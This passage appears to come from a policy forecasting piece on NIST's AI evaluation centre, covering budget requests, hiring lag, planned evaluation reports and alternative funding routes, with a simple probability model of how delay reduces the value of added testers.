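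The American plan shows how long the process takes. IFP points out that the administration prepared its $27 million request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. By NIST's estimate, 34 new posts would have provided only 25 person-years of work in fiscal 2027 even if Congress had granted the request on time, because filling them would take time. The plan calls for 8 evaluation reports in 2027, rising to 12 in 2029 and staying there through 2031. Twelve reports a year would cover one major release a month if developers don't speed up and each model needs only one report.

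An agency can also receive money before it can use it. NIST committed $38.2 million to AI work in fiscal 2025 out of a $51 million appropriation. A sudden $50 million for the centre in 2029 might therefore buy little extra testing until 2030.

To illustrate the effect of that delay, suppose that each year there is a 25 per cent chance that a dangerous capability spreads beyond anyone's control, for instance in a model whose weights people have already copied. Capacity that arrives in two years would then have a 56 per cent chance (0.75²) of being in time, and capacity that arrives in four years would have a 32 per cent chance (0.75⁴). If the value of testers depends only on their number and on whether they arrive in time, 40 testers in 2028 are worth about as much as 70 in 2030. If the annual chance were 10 per cent, 40 testers in 2028 would be worth only about as much as 49 in 2030, and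 it might make sense to build a larger team more slowly.

People who expect rapid progress should therefore pay more attention to routes that avoid the normal budget. IFP lists several. NIST could move money from its other research, the Commerce Department could use a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could lend staff or pay the centre for evaluations. Most of these could work within months, but none would count towards the $50 million, so the question about the appropriation could resolve No in a year when the centre's real capacity doubled.
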